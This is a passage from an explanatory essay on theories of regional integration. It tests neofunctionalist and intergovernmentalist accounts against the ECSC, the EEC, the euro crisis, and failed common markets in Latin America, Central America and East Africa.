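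Individual cases also look less like majority rule than the averages do. Golub and Ovádek examined 28 proposals on farm tariffs, most of which the Commission based on a treaty article that allowed majority voting. Before the 1974 announcement, the Council moved 10 of 11 such proposals to an article that usually required unanimity, and afterwards it moved 9 of 10. In 1975 only Ireland strongly opposed lower duties on several kinds of fish. A Commission official thought the prospect of a vote had softened Ireland's position. But the Council adopted the law under the unanimity article, with a duty of 15 per cent on mackerel instead of 12, and 12 per cent on herring instead of 8.

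In May 1982 the other governments overrode a British veto. Britain tried to hold up that year's farm prices until it got a better deal on the budget, and claimed a very important national interest. The others replied that its real interest was in the budget, and called a vote. The Council's ten members then had 63 votes, and a decision needed 45. Denmark and Greece joined Britain in refusing to vote because they wanted to protect the right to a veto, which left exactly 45. The prices would have failed if even Luxembourg, with two votes, had joined them. France, which had insisted on the veto in 1966, voted with the majority.

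*Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations* explains the veto as essentially an informal commitment by some member states to support one another. A country could block a decision if enough others refused to outvote it, whether or not they shared its objection. In 1982 Britain failed to block a decision because too few others supported it in this way. A month later, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the compromise was "not a legal document" (Hansard, 1982). Formal majority voting spread to many more subjects in 1987.

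### Hoffmann's critique and Haas's concession

The crisis was a serious problem for neofunctionalists, who had expected officials like Hallstein to steer governments into giving up more authority. In *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann set out the main objection to their theory, arguing that the nation-state was far from finished.

He thought governments would trade a loss on steel for a gain on wheat because they could compare the two. They wouldn't trade away control of defence or foreign policy, since no gain elsewhere would make up for losing something they regarded as vital. The six also had different positions in the world. West Germany depended on American protection, for example, while de Gaulle wanted independence from Washington. He expected the governments to disagree more as integration came closer to these subjects. Later writers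 turned this into a distinction between "low politics", such as trade, and "high politics", such as security.

Hoffmann was right that economic ties did not force governments to give up control. But the distinction between high and low politics fits the crisis poorly, because the fight began over farm subsidies, an economic issue. De Gaulle made it a question of sovereignty by objecting to how the Community would make decisions. A different French president might have bargained over the money and accepted some of the package.

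Haas conceded much of this in the preface he added to *The Uniting of Europe* in 1968. He had assumed that Western European politics would remain a step-by-step pursuit of practical economic interests. That left little room for a leader like de Gaulle, who had larger political aims and was willing to accept economic losses for them. Haas also accepted that practical interests are a weak foundation for common institutions, because people who support institutions only for the benefits can easily stop supporting them.

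Haas may have conceded slightly too much. French farmers did have a stake in the common market, and their discontent may have helped bring de Gaulle back to the table. But they could not make him accept majority voting, and Haas could not have used his 1958 theory to predict when a leader like de Gaulle would take office.

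## Did coal and steel integration cause the European Union?

The crisis of 1965 damaged Haas's theory as a forecast, but he might still have been right about the 1950s, when the ECSC's six members founded the EEC. The negotiators of the EEC treaty used the Treaty of Paris as a model, but that isn't enough to show that the ECSC caused the EEC. Most historians now think the ECSC's work in coal and steel did little to bring about the common market, but they disagree about what did.

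### Five explanations of the common market

Haas credited spillover, and Moravcsik credited commercial bargains. Milward thought governments gave up powers only where this helped them provide growth and welfare they could not have provided alone, so integration rescued the nation-state (summarised by van der Harst in *Introduction*, 2008). In *Showing Ideas as Causes* (2002), Parsons credited the convictions of a few French leaders. Alter and Steinberg suggest, more tentatively, that the ECSC helped because it was weak, which showed governments that they could control a supranational executive.

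If these explanations are right, the records of 1955 to 1957 should show different things:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Haas: spillover | Firms, unions and parties that had dealt with the ECSC ask for wider common institutions, with its officials leading them |
| Milward: rescue of the nation-state | Ministries want the EEC because it helps them deliver growth and welfare at home |
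| Moravcsik: commercial bargains | Exporters and farmers press for the EEC, and governments bargain over the terms |
| Parsons: ideas | People in the same party or ministry disagree, and the outcome depends on who holds office |
| Alter and Steinberg: reassurance | Governments accept the EEC more easily because the High Authority has turned out to be harmless |

The French records are the most important evidence. Most West German and Benelux leaders preferred a wider, looser trade agreement. Parsons argues that they settled for the EEC because they thought France would accept freer trade only in a small group with elaborate safeguards.

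Haas's theory fits these records poorly. Parsons found no French politician or interest group that had doubted the ECSC and that Monnet then persuaded to support wider common institutions. In July 1956 the business representatives on France's Economic Council voted unanimously to move the EEC talks to the OEEC. Moravcsik (2005), in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, adds that Monnet opposed the customs union so strongly in 1955 and 1956 that he repeatedly begged Spaak, Beyen and Adenauer to abandon it. This seems to conflict with Monnet's part in the compromise before Messina, but Parsons says he agreed to it reluctantly, because the other governments cared less about Euratom than he did.

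Moravcsik's own explanation starts with a change in trade after the war, when industrial countries came to trade less with poorer suppliers of raw materials and more with one another, often in similar manufactured goods. Most of this shift happened well before the EEC had finished cutting tariffs, so the EEC can't have caused it. The shift explains why every government wanted some kind of trade agreement in 1955, but not why France chose the EEC.

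A 1955 French finance ministry study found that the other five ECSC countries supplied 70 per cent of what France imported from the OEEC area. Opening the market to those five alone would therefore expose French firms to most of the competition they feared. In the OEEC, France could also apply its own safeguards when imports hurt an industry, while in the EEC it would need permission from common officials. French business concluded that the OEEC, the wider and weaker arrangement, was safer.

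In 1955 French farmers, supposedly the EEC's great champions, preferred contracts with one country at a time. Mollet's officials won them over in 1956 by promising stable export contracts. Here the government lobbied the farmers, whereas in Moravcsik's account farmers lobby the government. Van der Harst also reports Melissa Pine's finding that he used primary sources impressionistically. Moravcsik's account is stronger for West Germany and the Netherlands, where exporters did want freer trade.

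Milward's account has a similar problem with France. The ministries that the EEC was supposed to help, including finance, industry, agriculture and social affairs, reacted coldly to the Spaak report. In May 1956 Mollet approved talks based on the report, against the general feeling of his ministers.

Parsons accounts for this by dividing French politicians and officials into three camps. One wanted supranational institutions with West Germany, even without Britain. Another wanted loose cooperation under French and British leadership. The third wanted France to stay independent and make ordinary deals with other states. The camps didn't follow party lines, as they would have if economic or party interests had decided people's views. In the 1954 vote on the European Defence Community, the Socialists split 50 for and 53 against, the Radicals and their allies 41 to 44, and the conservative Independents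 66 to 28.

By late 1956 no more than a third of French deputies favoured the EEC on its merits. Mollet got it through because he controlled the agenda and his coalition needed him for other reasons. The treaties passed by 103 votes, so they would have failed if 52 deputies had switched sides. Parsons counts about 50 Socialists who had opposed the Defence Community but felt unable to vote against their party leader, and at least 20 opposition deputies who voted yes only to support Mollet's war in Algeria.

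This is the best-supported of the five explanations, but it has gaps. Many of the numbers are estimates, because French leaders avoided votes that set the options against each other. Parsons also treats Mollet's rise as unrelated to Europe, yet reports that President Coty chose him over the more popular Pierre Mendès France partly because Coty and Mollet both sympathised with supranational integration. Mollet's convictions would have made little difference if Adenauer had let Erhard end the talks.

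Alter and Steinberg cite no minister who was reassured by the High Authority's weakness. Reassured governments might also have given the EEC a strong executive, but the one they created was weaker than the High Authority. The best example in support of the argument is the German Social Democrats, whose fears about the Ruhr had not come true.

### The Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964

Neofunctionalists have much better evidence for the period after 1958, and the best of it comes from the Court of Justice. The EEC treaty gave the Commission weak means of enforcement. The Commission could sue a government, but the Court could only declare that the government had failed to meet its obligations. The treaty also provided for preliminary rulings, a procedure that began with the ECSC. A national judge who is unsure about Community law pauses the case, asks the Court, and then uses the answer to decide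 the case.

In 1960 Dutch customs charged a transport firm, Van Gend en Loos, 8 per cent duty on a chemical from West Germany. The duty had been 3 per cent when the EEC treaty took effect, and the treaty forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods. The firm complained to a Dutch tribunal, which asked the Court whether a private firm could rely on a promise that governments had made to each other. On 5 February 1963 the Court ruled that it could, rejecting the arguments of the Dutch, Belgian and West German governments.

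The next year's case began when Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, refused to pay a small electricity bill. He argued that Italy had broken the EEC treaty by nationalising the electricity industry. The Italian government thought the nationalisation law should apply because it was newer than the law by which Italy had approved the treaty. On 15 July 1964 the Court held that national laws could not override the treaty, however recent they were.

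Together, the two rulings let any importer enforce the treaty in an ordinary national court, without waiting for the Commission or a friendly government to act. Three of the six governments had argued against the position the court took in 1963, so they had hardly expected this when they signed the treaty. This is close to what Haas expected, which was that private firms and the Community's judges would extend its authority for their own reasons.

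Moravcsik agrees, and calls the Court a rare area where research has consistently confirmed neofunctionalist claims. But he thinks the Court needed unusual conditions: independent national courts with a reason to accept European law, European judges who favoured integration, plenty of firms with money at stake, and governments that could not quickly reverse a ruling. He also thinks governments usually knew what they were agreeing to. For example, they were warned that high farm prices would produce surpluses, but chose them anyway because lower prices were politically unpalatable.

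The preliminary ruling came only partly from coal and steel. The ECSC supplied the idea of a link between national courts and a common one. Under Article 41 of the Treaty of Paris, the Court could rule on whether a decision of the High Authority or the Council was valid. The EEC treaty added questions about what the treaty itself meant, and the cases of 1963 and 1964 both depended on questions of that kind. Alter and Steinberg therefore overstate the connection when they write that the EEC took over the preliminary ruling "wholesale" from the ECSC. They also point out that the Court never became a force for integration within coal and steel.

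Van der Harst reports a less visible version of the same process among officials. The historians Ann-Christina Lauring Knudsen and Morten Rasmussen found that by the 1960s, committees of national civil servants in Brussels had grown into a new political system that the drafters of the EEC treaty had not planned. Lindberg had expected something like this. This process also started in the EEC and owed little to the ECSC.

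### Haas's verdict and the Single European Act

By the mid-1970s Haas had lost faith in his theory. In *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975), he argued that scholars should treat regional integration as a subordinate part of the more general problem of how governments cope when their economies depend on one another. Moravcsik quoted a line making this argument at the start of *The Choice for Europe* (1998).

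In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) named three assumptions in integration theory that fitted governments' behaviour less and less. These were that integration would end in a recognisable set of institutions, that members would favour their regional partners over outsiders when the two conflicted, and that governments would take decisions in small, disconnected steps. The oil crisis illustrates the trouble with the second assumption, because in 1974 eight of the Community's nine members joined the American-led International Energy Agency, while France stayed out.

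Haas called the theories obsolescent, which is a weaker criticism than calling them wrong about the past. Ten years later, the Single European Act led other scholars to revive neofunctionalism. Moravcsik says scholars habitually criticise the theory when integration stalls and rediscover it when integration advances.

The Single European Act of 1986 allowed the Council to pass most laws for the single market by majority vote. By then the members had long since abolished tariffs among themselves, but national product rules could still keep goods out. West Germany, for example, required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which excluded a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent. In 1979 the Court ruled that West Germany needed a good reason to keep out a drink that was lawfully on sale in France. In 1985 the Commission, under its new president Jacques Delors,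 listed about 300 measures needed to remove such barriers by the end of 1992.

On the spillover reading, the customs union exposed further barriers, the Court ruled against them case by case, and the Commission drew up a programme to remove them. This is a strong argument. Even Moravcsik accepts that the Commission or Parliament got governments to agree to parts of the single market programme that they would not have agreed to on their own, though he considers this nearly the only verified case.

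Intergovernmentalists reply that the pressure came from outside the Community's institutions. Companies were investing more across borders and running into conflicting national rules, and the big governments had come to favour freer markets. Margaret Thatcher's government, which had tried to veto a decision on farm prices in 1982, accepted majority voting in 1986 because it wanted the single market. That suggests that Britain cared more about getting the single market than about keeping its veto.

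Coal and steel integration plays little part in either reading. The ECSC's steel quotas protected producers from competition, whereas the single market exposed them to more.

Delors predicted in 1988 that 80 per cent of economic law, and perhaps of tax and social law, would come from the Community within ten years. Moravcsik cites later studies that put the European share of national rule-making at 10 to 20 per cent. Common authority grew a great deal, but it did not spread from trade into pensions, schools and health care.

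### Monetary union

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set a timetable for a single currency, and eleven countries adopted the euro in 1999. The spillover argument is that the single market led to the euro by removing one way of keeping exchange rates stable. In the 1980s most members tied their currencies together, with the German mark as the anchor. Suppose West Germany's central bank set its interest rate at 8 per cent while France wanted 5 per cent to reduce unemployment. Investors would sell francs and buy marks, and the franc would fall. France could match the German rate, let the franc drop, or stop investors from moving their money abroad. Members gave up the last option in 1988, when they agreed to free capital movements as part of the single market. A country that wanted a stable currency then had to follow German interest rates without any say in them. A common central bank would give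 France a vote on interest rates.

Intergovernmentalists reply that capital was becoming mobile everywhere, with or without the Community. Moravcsik also finds that governments' views on money changed only slowly over four decades, though German policy reversed after reunification, an important exception. Britain is even harder to explain by spillover, because it belonged to the single market for decades while keeping its own currency, as Sweden still does. Economic links made the euro attractive to some governments but not necessary. Its timing can't be explained without France's wish for a say over interest rates and West Germany's wish to calm its neighbours during reunification.

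### Failing forward

The Maastricht Treaty created a common central bank but left bank supervision, bank rescues and most public borrowing to national governments. This division became dangerous after 2009, when investors doubted whether Greece could repay its debts, then whether Ireland and others could afford to rescue their banks. Banks held a lot of their own governments' bonds, so doubts about a government's finances and doubts about its banks reinforced each other. Countries in the euro could not respond by devaluing their currency.

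In *Failing Forward* (2016), Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier argued that governments with different interests agree on the least that all can accept, so they build something incomplete. The missing parts later cause a crisis, and governments respond with another incomplete reform, which leads to the next crisis. The argument combines Moravcsik's account of each bargain with Haas's account of the sequence. Niemann and Ioannou (2015), in *European economic integration in times of crisis*, likewise trace the reforms mainly to problems caused by the unfinished design of 1992.

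The reforms fit the pattern fairly well. The euro countries set up a permanent rescue fund in 2012, and the European Central Bank began supervising the largest banks in 2014. Governments left out common deposit insurance, which the Commission proposed in 2015. But an intergovernmentalist can cite the rescue fund as evidence of national control, because the euro countries created it by a separate treaty that lets Germany block major loans.

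The ECSC is evidence against failing forward as a general law. It was incomplete too, but when a crisis exposed its weakness in coal in 1959, governments bypassed it rather than strengthening it. This was probably because retreat was less dangerous than it would have been with the euro. Belgium could restrict its coal trade for a while at little risk to anyone else, but a country that left the euro would have risked a run on its banks and a default on debts it owed in euros. Retreat was also tolerable in the migration crisis of 2015, when several governments reintroduced checks at borders they had agreed to leave open. The checks were inconvenient but bearable, and the governments failed to agree on a lasting way to share out asylum seekers.

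### Voters

Haas could largely ignore public opinion in the 1950s. Parsons cites an October 1950 poll in which only 9 per cent of French voters could identify the basic features of the Schuman Plan. Two years later, 28 per cent had still not heard of it. Only thirty deputies were present to vote on the EEC and Euratom treaties.

Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992, and French voters approved it with just 51 per cent. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution, and in 2016 Britain voted to leave the EU. Postfunctionalists, who developed their theory in the 2000s, argue that integration now affects people's sense of national identity, so parties compete over it and leaders can no longer settle it quietly with interest groups. Countries may still need a common authority to solve a shared problem, but voters can refuse to grant it.

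Schimmelfennig (2014), in *European integration in the Euro crisis*, called the crisis a puzzle for this theory because governments gave technical bodies major new powers when hardship and public anger were at a peak. He thought neofunctionalism explained the result well enough, because the euro's existence had changed what governments wanted. They had kept most of the reforms away from voters. Bank supervision is also dull, and few people feel that their national identity depends on it. Integration stalled on asylum policy, which is neither dull nor easy to keep from voters.

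Defence should be harder still, since it touches identity and what Hoffmann called vital interests. In May 2025 the Council adopted SAFE, a scheme under which the EU borrows up to €150 billion and lends it to member states to buy weapons, mostly from European producers. The Council used an emergency article that needs only a qualified majority of governments and gives the European Parliament no vote, and the Parliament challenged this in court. A neofunctionalist would point out that the EU had learned to borrow on this scale during the pandemic, when it raised a €750 billion recovery fund, and then used the same tool for defence.

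That sequence fits poorly with Moravcsik's 2005 claim that the EU had reached a plateau and had little capacity to spend. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection explain the timing of SAFE better than any earlier EU policy does. Governments found common borrowing useful and extended it, while still deciding what to buy and commanding their own armies.

### Europe without the ECSC

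If Schuman had been out of office in May 1950, France would still have wanted some control over the Ruhr, and it had two other policies available. Some French diplomats were preparing to ask for stronger powers for the International Authority for the Ruhr. After Schuman's announcement, two French ministers held secret talks with the British about moving the whole subject into the OEEC. Both policies would probably have produced something weak, because the United States wanted West Germany free of special controls and Britain disliked binding authority.

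Without the ECSC, the economy would have been little different, because the ECSC changed little in coal and steel. Adenauer would have waited longer for equal treatment, perhaps until West Germany joined NATO. West Germany would probably have joined sooner, though, because France could hardly have proposed the European army plan that delayed its entry without the ECSC as a model.

The larger difference would have come in 1955. The foreign ministers went to Messina partly to replace Monnet as ECSC president. Without the ECSC, those six ministers would have had no regular reason to meet without Britain. Beyen would still have wanted a customs union, because the Dutch had been interested in one since the 1930s. But he would probably have had to pursue it in the OEEC, where Britain's free trade area would have been the obvious alternative.

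Without the Coal and Steel Community, a French leader with Mollet's convictions could still have insisted on a smaller and stronger community. But he would have had no treaty to copy and no group of six governments already used to working together. Parsons's evidence suggests that Mollet barely succeeded even with those advantages.

The opportunity would also have closed quickly. Before he returned to power in 1958, de Gaulle told an ally that they would tear up the European treaties. He kept the EEC because it already existed. Adenauer made keeping it a condition of good relations, and it was a convenient way to keep Britain out. At the end of 1958 de Gaulle devalued the franc by 17.5 per cent, and French industry soon became more competitive. Parsons argues that West Germany and the Benelux countries had accepted the EEC only because a weak France would not agree to anything looser. By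 1960 those countries would have had no reason to offer France the EEC, and without a common market to threaten, de Gaulle could not have extracted a common farm policy from West Germany.

Some kind of European cooperation would have continued without the ECSC. Van der Harst reports Loth's view that four forces drove integration: the need for peace, the German question, the demands of productivity, and the wish to hold one's own against the new world powers. All four were at work before 1950. Patel (2020) stresses in *Why the EU Became “Europe”* that the EU's forerunners were never the only attempt at regional integration in Europe, and the OEEC and the Council of Europe were both older than the ECSC.

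Living standards might not have been very different either. In *The Economic Impact of European Integration*, Eichengreen and Boltho examine how far Europe would have grown much the same without common institutions. According to Strauss (2008) in the Financial Times, they estimated that European incomes would have been about 5 per cent lower without the European Union. That estimate covers everything from the ECSC to the euro, so coal and steel's share must be tiny.

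Without the ECSC, Western Europe would probably have had a large free trade area that included Britain, bilateral contracts for farm trade, and no common court where an importer could challenge a customs office. A union with its own law and currency might have come later, but governments would have had to design it from scratch when France and West Germany needed it less.

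## Why did integration stall in Latin America, Central America and East Africa?

Other groups of countries tried to build common markets soon after the six members of the ECSC did, and comparing them with the six gives some idea of which European conditions mattered. By 1980 a free trade area covering most of Latin America, a common market in Central America and a community in East Africa had all stalled or collapsed. East Africa's failure is the most surprising, because its three countries started with a shared currency, which the six did not get until 1999.

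### Nine variables

In the early 1960s Haas wanted to know whether neofunctionalism worked outside Europe. In *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration* (1964), he and his graduate student Philippe Schmitter asked whether economic integration automatically leads to political unity, and proposed nine variables for predicting when it would. Four describe the countries before they unite, two the terms on which they unite, and three what happens afterward.

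The table applies the nine conditions to the Latin American Free Trade Association (LAFTA), founded in 1960. The scores are illustrative and are not Haas and Schmitter's own. They are based mostly on the history in the economist Miguel Wionczek's *The Rise and the Decline of Latin American Economic Integration* (Wionczek, 1970).

| Variable | LAFTA's record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size and power of the members | Three large countries, several middling ones and a few very poor ones | Mixed |
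| Trade and other dealings beforehand | 6 per cent of members' exports went to one another in 1960 | Low |
| Pluralism | Free parties and unions in some countries, dictatorship in others | Mixed |
| Similar outlook among elites | Economic planners favoured integration, but many manufacturers did not | Mixed |
| Governments' purposes | All wanted industry, and each wanted it at home | Mixed |
| Powers of the union | No independent executive, and a separate negotiation over each tariff | Low |
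| Style of decision-making | Hard bargaining, product by product | Low |
| Trade and other dealings afterwards | Rapid growth until 1966, then almost none | Mixed |
| Governments' ability to adapt | They postponed their targets when they ran into trouble | Low |

The six would have scored high on most of these in 1957. But nobody can know the last three scores at the start, and the method has no rule for how many low scores will make a union fail. Schmitter complained in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002) that vague definitions had made it hard for researchers to agree on scores.

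Haas and Schmitter also thought unequal gains could help integration. Governments that all got roughly what they expected would have little reason to change anything, but a crisis over unequal gains might push them all to extend common authority. They admitted that a disappointed government might prefer to weaken the common institutions instead. Many governments were disappointed over the next fifteen years.

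### Eleven thousand tariff cuts

LAFTA grew out of the work of the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America, led by the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch. The Commission's staff thought Latin American countries had gone about as far as they could in replacing imports with goods made for their national markets, and would need a bigger market to make machinery and chemicals.

Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay signed the Treaty of Montevideo in February 1960, and four more countries had joined by 1968. They planned to free most of their trade with one another in twelve years. Each government chose the products on its own national list, and every year it had to lower its duties on that list by 8 per cent of the average duty it charged outsiders. A common list covered goods that all members would free permanently, and every three years it had to cover another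 quarter of their trade.

Governments could start by cutting tariffs on products they didn't make. They had made more than 11,000 tariff cuts by the end of 1969, yet in 1967 food and raw materials still accounted for about 70 per cent of trade among the members. Governments also failed to agree on the second instalment of the common list in 1967, mainly because of wheat and oil.

Trade within LAFTA rose from $300 million in 1960 to more than $700 million in 1966, or 10 per cent of members' exports. It then did not grow for a year and reached only about $780 million in 1968, although members' trade with the rest of the world was growing well. Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which had traded with one another for generations, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the trade within LAFTA.

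In December 1969 the members signed the Caracas Protocol, which moved the deadline to 1980 and reduced the yearly cut from 8 per cent to 2.9 per cent. Eleven years of the new cuts would total about 32 per cent, the same as four years under the old rule. The members also suspended the common list until at least 1974.

Wionczek considers the protocol a victory for Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. These three could already export as much to their neighbours as they wanted for the time being, and they saw no reason to make concessions to poorer members, which feared becoming a market for the big three's surplus manufactures.

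The Commission had also been wrong about the limits of national markets. New factories kept opening behind the big three's tariffs, and Latin America's commodity exports grew from $9.2 billion in 1963 to $11.4 billion in 1968. Foreign suppliers offered one country after another credit for plants that duplicated what its neighbours were building. The shortage that had made a common scheme look urgent went away, as had happened with oil and Euratom.

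Haas had expected firms to press for wider common authority. But Venezuelan manufacturers campaigned against joining a smaller common market with the country's Andean neighbours, because they were making good profits behind high tariffs. They succeeded, and the other countries signed the agreement without Venezuela in 1969.

The Latin American Free Trade Association (LAFTA) never had much authority to spread, so it isn't a fair test of spillover from a strong body. It does show that freeing trade product by product creates few supporters. In 1980 its members replaced it with the Latin American Integration Association, which has no deadline for free trade and lets any group of members make a deal without the rest.

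### Central America: fast growth and a war

The Central American Common Market looked far more promising. Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua signed its main treaty in December 1960, and Costa Rica joined soon after. They freed almost all the trade among them within a few years. Their imports from one another rose by about a third a year, from $37 million in 1961 to $259 million in 1968. Around two-thirds of this trade was in manufactured goods. They also set up a development bank, a monetary council, a clearing house for payments and an institute for industrial research.

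The gains were smaller than they appear from the trade figures. Wionczek cites estimates that the common market contributed only about one percentage point of the region's 7 per cent annual growth between 1961 and 1966. The members charged high duties on finished goods from outside and low duties on parts, so firms imported the parts and finished them locally. In extreme cases they only bottled or packed the product. Much of the profit went to foreign companies.

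A member could lose from the common market. Suppose an imported shirt costs $2.00 and Honduras charges a duty of 25 per cent, so shoppers pay $2.50 and the treasury gets 50 cents. The common market raises the duty on outside shirts to 50 per cent, which brings their price to $3.00. A Salvadoran shirt at $2.90 enters duty-free, so Hondurans buy that instead. On each shirt, the shopper pays 40 cents more and the treasury loses 50 cents, so Honduras is 90 cents worse off.

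El Salvador would lose in the same way on Honduran manufactures, but Honduras had few to sell. The new factories went mostly to Guatemala and El Salvador, followed by Costa Rica. Honduras and Nicaragua depended mainly on farming, and the members had not managed to free much trade in farm goods. From 1966, when the whole region began to run short of foreign currency, Honduras and Nicaragua asked for special treatment.

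In early 1969 Nicaragua broke the treaty by putting levies on its neighbours' goods. It removed them once the other members had ratified several overdue agreements, including one to stop governments competing for factories with tax breaks. This is close to what Haas and Schmitter had hoped for, since a disappointed member caused a crisis that led to more common rules.

A few months later, in July 1969, El Salvador invaded Honduras. El Salvador was small and crowded, and since the 1930s many of its landless people had moved, mostly illegally, to farm empty valleys in Honduras. The Honduran military government wanted to calm its landless peasants without taking land from the big estates, so it chose land occupied by Salvadorans for its land reform. Fans had fought at World Cup qualifying matches between the two countries in June, which gave the conflict its nickname, the Football War. The Organization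 of American States imposed a ceasefire about four days after the invasion, but skirmishes continued.

The common market was at most a minor cause of the war, because the migration began decades before the market did. Still, Wionczek argues that economic growth without social reform had sharpened tensions in both countries. The members had let goods and, for the most part, capital move freely, but their common institutions had never discussed the movement of workers. A neofunctionalist would have expected this gap to create demand for a common migration policy. Instead, governments treated migration as a security matter and did not address it until it led to fighting.

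Trade between El Salvador and Honduras stopped, and Honduras blocked Salvadoran goods on their way to Nicaragua and Costa Rica. At the end of 1970 Honduras put duties back on imports from its partners, which in effect took it out of the common market. The two countries did not sign a peace treaty until 1980.

### East Africa: a union that came first

Britain integrated Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika (which became Tanzania in 1964) before they could decide for themselves. A railway ran from the port of Mombasa through Kenya to Uganda. By the 1920s the three had a customs union and a common currency, the East African shilling. They later shared an airline, a postal service, an income tax department and research institutes. In June 1963 their leaders announced that they would form a federation that year.

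Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania did not federate, because Uganda in particular was unwilling to give up powers it had only just gained. The three countries also disagreed over who benefited from their common market. Most European settlers had gone to Kenya, foreign firms had clustered in Nairobi, and by the 1960s Kenya made roughly 70 per cent of the region's manufactures. Uganda and Tanzania bought these goods at prices kept high by tariffs and lost customs revenue, as Honduras did in Central America.

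In 1964 the governments of Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika tried to share out new industries, and Tanganyika was to get the region's tyre factory. Kenya never ratified the agreement, and by the early 1970s both Kenya and Tanganyika (by then part of Tanzania) had one. In 1965 the three governments decided to issue separate currencies.

The treaty that founded the East African Community in 1967 was meant to make integration fairer to Tanzania and Uganda. A country with a deficit in manufactured goods could tax its partners' goods at up to half the common external tariff. If the duty on shirts from outside the Community was 30 per cent, Uganda could charge up to 15 per cent on Kenyan ones. A new development bank, to which all three countries contributed equally, would lend 38.75 per cent of its money in Tanzania, the same in Uganda and only 22.5 per cent in Kenya. The governments also moved the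 Community's headquarters to Arusha in Tanzania and spread the head offices of the shared services among the three countries.

These arrangements depended on the three presidents continuing to agree, since they formed the Community's highest body and each had a veto. In January 1971 Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania refused to meet Amin, so that body never met again. Kenya was moving towards private business and Tanzania towards state ownership, which made it harder to agree on investment. By the mid-1970s the national branches of the railway were withholding money from its head office in Nairobi.

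The airline failed at the start of 1977. Kenya founded its own, and Tanzania closed its border with Kenya. That summer the partners did not approve a new budget, and the Community stopped functioning. They did not agree on how to divide its property until 1984.

East Africa is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared services bind governments together. When the three countries split up the railway and the airline, both lost efficiency, as functional spillover would predict, but the governments accepted the loss.

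### Why politics came early

The American political scientist Joseph Nye studied East Africa in the early 1960s. In *Comparing Common Markets* (Nye, 1970), he pointed out that neofunctionalism reflected its origins in 1950s Europe, and he revised it to fit poorer regions.

Haas had expected experts and interest groups to deal with technical questions first, and presidents and voters to take notice only when common authority had grown. Nye found that in poorer countries integration turned political almost at once. These countries had few factories, the state ran much of the economy, and new leaders had promised rapid development. Where to build a single tyre factory therefore became a question for the president, whereas officials could have settled it in a region with twenty such factories.

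Nye also paid more attention than Haas to what governments believed. Integration was more likely to continue if members thought the gains were fair, if they saw a shared outside pressure, and if the costs were low or hard to see. Members' beliefs about fairness need not match their actual gains. Tanzania and Uganda may have gained something from the shared market, but their governments compared themselves with Kenya, which gained more.

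The ECSC was political from the beginning, as the fight over the Ruhr's cartels showed, so early politics can't fully explain why integration stalled elsewhere. The difference may be that Western European governments could compensate one another across many industries, while East African governments often had only the next factory to bargain over.

### Schmitter's alternatives to spillover

Schmitter's work in Latin America convinced him that spillover was only one of several outcomes. He distinguished the scope of a common body, meaning how many subjects it covers, from its level of authority, meaning how much it can decide for its members. Malamud (2005), in *Spillover in European and South American Integration*, sets out his scheme. Take a body that supervises tariffs and needs every government's consent:

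- **Spillover:** it takes on farm prices as well and begins to decide by majority.
- **Spill-around:** governments cooperate on more subjects, such as transport and energy, but give the common bodies no more authority.
- **Build-up:** it still deals only with tariffs but now decides by majority.
- **Retrenchment:** it gives up some of its subjects and gets stronger powers over the rest.
- **Muddle-about:** it takes on more subjects and loses some of its authority.
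- **Spill-back:** governments take back both subjects and powers.

A body can also stay as it is, which Schmitter calls encapsulation and considers the normal result. It provides a useful service, its clients are content, and its officials avoid risks. Central America's bank, monetary council and research institute look like spill-around, because they extended cooperation to new subjects without strengthening the centre. East Africa's spill-back began when it gave up its shared currency in 1965, and went much further in 1977.

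Schmitter also suggests why success can endanger integration. Rising trade usually helps, but weak governments become defensive if it rises too fast for them to cope with. Central American trade grew sevenfold in seven years. Similarly, members satisfied with their share see no need for change, mildly dissatisfied ones ask for more common action, and very dissatisfied ones leave. Nicaragua in early 1969 was perhaps in the middle group and Honduras in the last. But Schmitter does not say where one group ends and the next begins, so it is easier to use the idea to explain a result afterward than to predict one.

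### Mattli's two conditions

In *The Logic of Regional Integration* (1999), the political scientist Walter Mattli compares successful and failed schemes since the nineteenth century and explains their outcomes by two main conditions. The first is demand, which requires firms to expect large gains from a bigger market and press governments for common rules. The second is supply, which depends on a leading state that can coordinate the rules and compensate members who lose. Schmitter calls Mattli's spare approach the opposite of his own.

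Haas and Schmitter had already noticed the second condition in the Zollverein, the customs union that Prussia led among the German states. They attributed much of its success to Prussia's huge market and to Prussia's efforts to keep its partners satisfied, sometimes at a short-term loss. But they added that it took a short war to turn the customs union into a political union.

Mattli's explanation fits LAFTA best. Few firms there depended on their neighbours' markets, and none of the three largest members wanted to pay for integration. In Central America, manufacturers gained from the common market, but no member was rich enough to compensate Honduras. The United States gave aid on condition that members did not interfere with market forces or foreign investors, so it was unlikely to pay for moving factories to Honduras.

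Kenya is a difficult case. It was clearly East Africa's leading economy, its manufacturers wanted access to the common market, and it agreed to terms that favoured its partners. But it was also a poor country, and the main measure to help its partners, a tax on Kenyan goods, worked by restricting that market.

The six don't fit Mattli's second condition perfectly either, because they had no undisputed leader. France proposed the ECSC and set many of the EEC's terms, while West Germany provided much of the money, and American pressure helped bring them together. The condition is more convincing if it only requires somebody to pay, as the High Authority did for Belgium's miners in 1959.

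### What governments revived

Malamud, in *Regional Integration in Latin America*, dates a recovery to the early 1990s and says that none of the region's blocs fits easily into the theories. The later versions have a mixture of powers:

- The Central American states founded a new organisation in 1991, with a court that only some of them accept and a parliament that can't pass binding laws.
- Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded Mercosur in 1991. It aimed at a common market, but governments decide by consensus and it has no independent executive.
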